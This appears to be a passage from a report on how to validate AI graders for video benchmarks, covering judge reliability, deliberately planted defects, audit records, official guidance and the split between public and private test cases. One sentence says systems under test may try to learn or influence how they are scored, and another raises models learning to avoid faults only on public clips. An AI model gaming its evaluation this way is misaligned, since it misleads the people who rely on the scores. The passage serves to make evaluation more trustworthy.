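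Measured savings in labels have been modest. In Dorner and colleagues' tests on two text benchmarks, using a model as a judge less than doubled the effective number of labels, except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. In the earlier applications they reviewed, the increase rarely exceeded 50%. Letting the judge report a probability instead of a yes or no helped a little.

Another idea is to drop the grader's least reliable verdicts. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with people on 68.34% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbots. The paper's method trains a classifier to predict when GPT-5.2 will agree with people, and uses it to select which verdicts to keep.

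### Defects planted on purpose

A random sample of human labels contains few examples of any rare fault. If 2% of a model's clips show a hovering push, 200 labels will include about four such clips, too few to tell whether the grader can detect the fault. A benchmark maker can get more examples by deliberately damaging good outputs, and will then know the right verdict in advance.

*BabelJudge* (KC, 2026) uses this method to test judges of text in several languages. A program damages a good answer in one of five ways: cutting off the end, shuffling the sentences, changing numbers, removing names, or padding the answer with repeated sentences. The judge then chooses between the original and the damaged version, once in each order. KC tested one small judge, Qwen2.5-7B, with ten good answers per language.

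| Language | Chose the original | Same verdict in both orders | Chose the padded version when there was one |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 81.5% | 63% | 7.5% |
| Hindi | 83.5% | 67% | 25% |
| Arabic | 77% | 64% | 17.5% |
| Swahili | 66% | 48% | 17.5% |

The last column corresponds to only 3 of 40 verdicts in English and 10 of 40 in Hindi, all from the same ten answers per language, so the differences there are tentative. KC also combines the measures into one reliability score, but the separate columns are more useful because KC set the score's penalties by hand.

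The labels are right only if the damage really occurs. To find names, KC's program looks for capitalized or similar words, but the Hindi and Arabic scripts have no capital letters. The program may therefore leave some answers in those languages unchanged, and the judge would be choosing between two copies of the same text. Anyone who plants defects should have a person confirm a sample of them.

*BabelJudge* also defines nine ways to damage the record of an agent's work, such as changing a tool's input, inventing a tool call, or altering a tool's result. KC gives no results for these. They would suit testing agent graders, because planting an error in a tracker's output would show whether the grader notices that the measurement contradicts the frames.

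#### False alarms and edited clips

BabelJudge always gives its judge two answers, which signals that one may be better. Most video graders see one clip at a time, so testing them also requires clips without errors. If a grader fails 70 of 100 hovering pushes, that is not evidence that it can detect hovering if it also fails 70 of 100 clips in which the gripper makes contact.

The best clean clip is identical to the damaged one except for the defect. With a simulator, the maker can render the same scene twice, once with contact and once with a gap. If the maker edits an existing clip instead, the edit may leave a visible seam, and the grader may fail the clip for the seam without noticing the gap. The clean clip should then get an equally large but harmless edit, so that both clips are likely to show similar signs of editing.

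Small tests leave wide margins of error here too. Diao and colleagues' judge reported black frames in all 15 videos that had them, but a judge that misses 18% of such videos could still produce that result.

#### From planted defects to error rates

The correction requires the grader's specificity, which depends on the faults a model actually produces, so the catch rate for a planted defect can't be used in its place. Suppose a grader catches 95% of blurred clips and 30% of hovering pushes, and passes 90% of good clips. Two models each get 60% of their clips right but fail in different ways.

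| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of bad clips that are blurred | 80% | 20% |
| Share of bad clips that are hovering pushes | 20% | 80% |
| Grader's specificity | 0.82 | 0.43 |
| Observed pass rate | 61% | 77% |

The grader applies the same standard to both models, yet B leads by 16 points. This is one way error rates can differ between models, as they did in Fiedler's biology test. Planted defects show which faults the grader misses, and human labels show how common those faults are in each model's clips.

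Clips with known scores can also reveal changes in the grader over time. *SoK* (Nagl, 2026), a survey of methods for grading law exams, describes one safeguard in human marking, where organizers slip in scripts with known scores to detect when an examiner becomes stricter or more lenient. A live benchmark could similarly mix 50 known clips into every grading run.

### What the record should contain

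Score correction and planted defects both rely on the benchmark maker's honesty and care, but a detailed record lets other people check the work. By Nagl's standard, grading is auditable when an outsider can check the criteria, how the grader applied them to each answer, and the final decision. The table adapts this standard to video and adds items from Yang and colleagues' audit list and Fiedler's checklist.

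| Item in the record | What an outsider can rule out |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the grader model, its settings and the date | A new version of the grader caused the change in scores |
| Full prompts and every version of the rubric | Two models faced different wording or pass marks |
| Versions of the tools, with their saved outputs | The grader invented a measurement, or an update changed it |
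| The clips and the frames that the grader received | The decisive moment fell between two frames |
| The grader's raw replies | The program misread a verdict |
| Unreadable replies and the fallback rule | Default verdicts raised or lowered a score |
| Every intermediate finding and verdict | A later step overturned a correct finding |
| Results of repeated runs and planted defects | The maker published a lucky run, or the grader can't detect the fault |
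| Each human label, with the model whose clip it concerns | The grader's errors favor one model |

Fallback rules can change a score substantially. Suppose the program can't read the grader's reply for 8% of the clips, and the grader passes 60% of the others. The score is 55% if an unreadable reply counts as a fail, 60% if the program drops the clip, and 63% if the reply counts as a pass. When unreadable replies are more common for one model, perhaps because its clips lead to longer reports, the rule also affects the ranking. Yang and colleagues kept no log of unreadable replies in their debate experiment, so they couldn't tell how much of its large effect was real. They recommend publishing the number of readable replies and comparing two graders only on items where both replies were readable.

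A grader can do well on one measure and still have a fault that another would reveal. Norman and colleagues found two judges, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, that had test-retest reliability above 0.95 but also strong position bias. If the record had included only the repeat runs, both would have looked like excellent graders.

A record of changes to the rubric matters because benchmark makers often discover a flaw partway through grading. German examination law requires examiners to apply the same standards to every exam script, and Nagl proposes that any correction to a rubric should also apply to scripts already graded. A benchmark maker who decides in October that hovering pushes should fail has to regrade the clips from August or publish the two sets of scores separately.

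Even after the provider withdraws the grader model, outsiders with a complete record can compare the saved findings with the clips, recount the verdicts, change the fallback rule, and redo the correction from the human labels. They could also run a different grader on the same clips and see where its verdicts differ.

#### Official guidance

The UK's AI Security Institute warned in a July 2025 post that evaluators need to test a model-based grader on the specific task before they rely on it. That month, the institute also introduced a statistical framework for estimating the grader's reliability and answering the main research question in one analysis.

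The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) invited comments until March 31, 2026 on AI 800-2, a draft guide to automated benchmarks of language models. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge." A companion document, AI 800-3, covers the uncertainty of benchmark scores and illustrates its statistical models with 22 language models on three benchmarks.

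The *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, 2026) covers the practical work of an automated evaluation, from designing the protocol and writing the code to tracking results and debugging. According to *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2026), the NAAIMES document is written for outside evaluators and organizations that assess models for governments and businesses.

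These documents focus on language models, so makers of video benchmarks have to add the clips, sampled frames and tracker outputs to what they recommend. The law is stricter about AI that grades people. Nagl notes that the EU's AI Act treats systems that evaluate students' learning as high-risk and, from December 2, 2027, imposes duties that include logging and human oversight.

### Public and held-out cases

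A record is easiest to check when the cases are public, because anyone can follow a score from the clip to the verdict. But developers can tune their models to public cases. Held-out cases protect against this, though outsiders then have to trust the scores. Systems under test may also try to learn or influence how they are scored, so a benchmark maker has to keep the grading separate from them.

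HarnessEval-W's mix of 100 public cases and 230 private ones is a reasonable compromise. The public cases are enough to check the grader. If an auditor examines 100 randomly chosen verdicts and finds no mistakes, the error rate is very likely below 3%. But 100 cases are too few to rank similar models, because the margin of error on the difference between two pass rates near 50% is about 14 points. Using the 230 private cases reduces that margin to about 9 points.

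Comparing the two sets can also reveal tuning, but only if it is substantial. If a model passes 70% of the public cases and 60% of the private ones, the margin of error on the difference is about 11 points, so chance could explain the 10-point gap. The private cases might also be harder. A gap is more suspicious if one model does 20 points worse on the private set while the other models do about equally well on both.

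A benchmark maker can make the private scores easier to trust by giving an independent auditor the full record under a confidentiality agreement. Publishing a cryptographic fingerprint of the private cases beforehand would also help. This short code reveals nothing useful about the cases, but it no longer matches if anyone alters them. When the maker retires a private case, outsiders can compare it with the fingerprint and inspect its clips, traces and verdicts.

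Retiring cases makes scores from different years harder to compare, because the replacements may be easier. To measure the difference, the maker can run a few older models on the new cases and keep some of the old cases in use for another year. People also need to label some private clips. If a model has learned to avoid its usual faults on the public clips, the grader's error rates measured there won't apply to the private ones.
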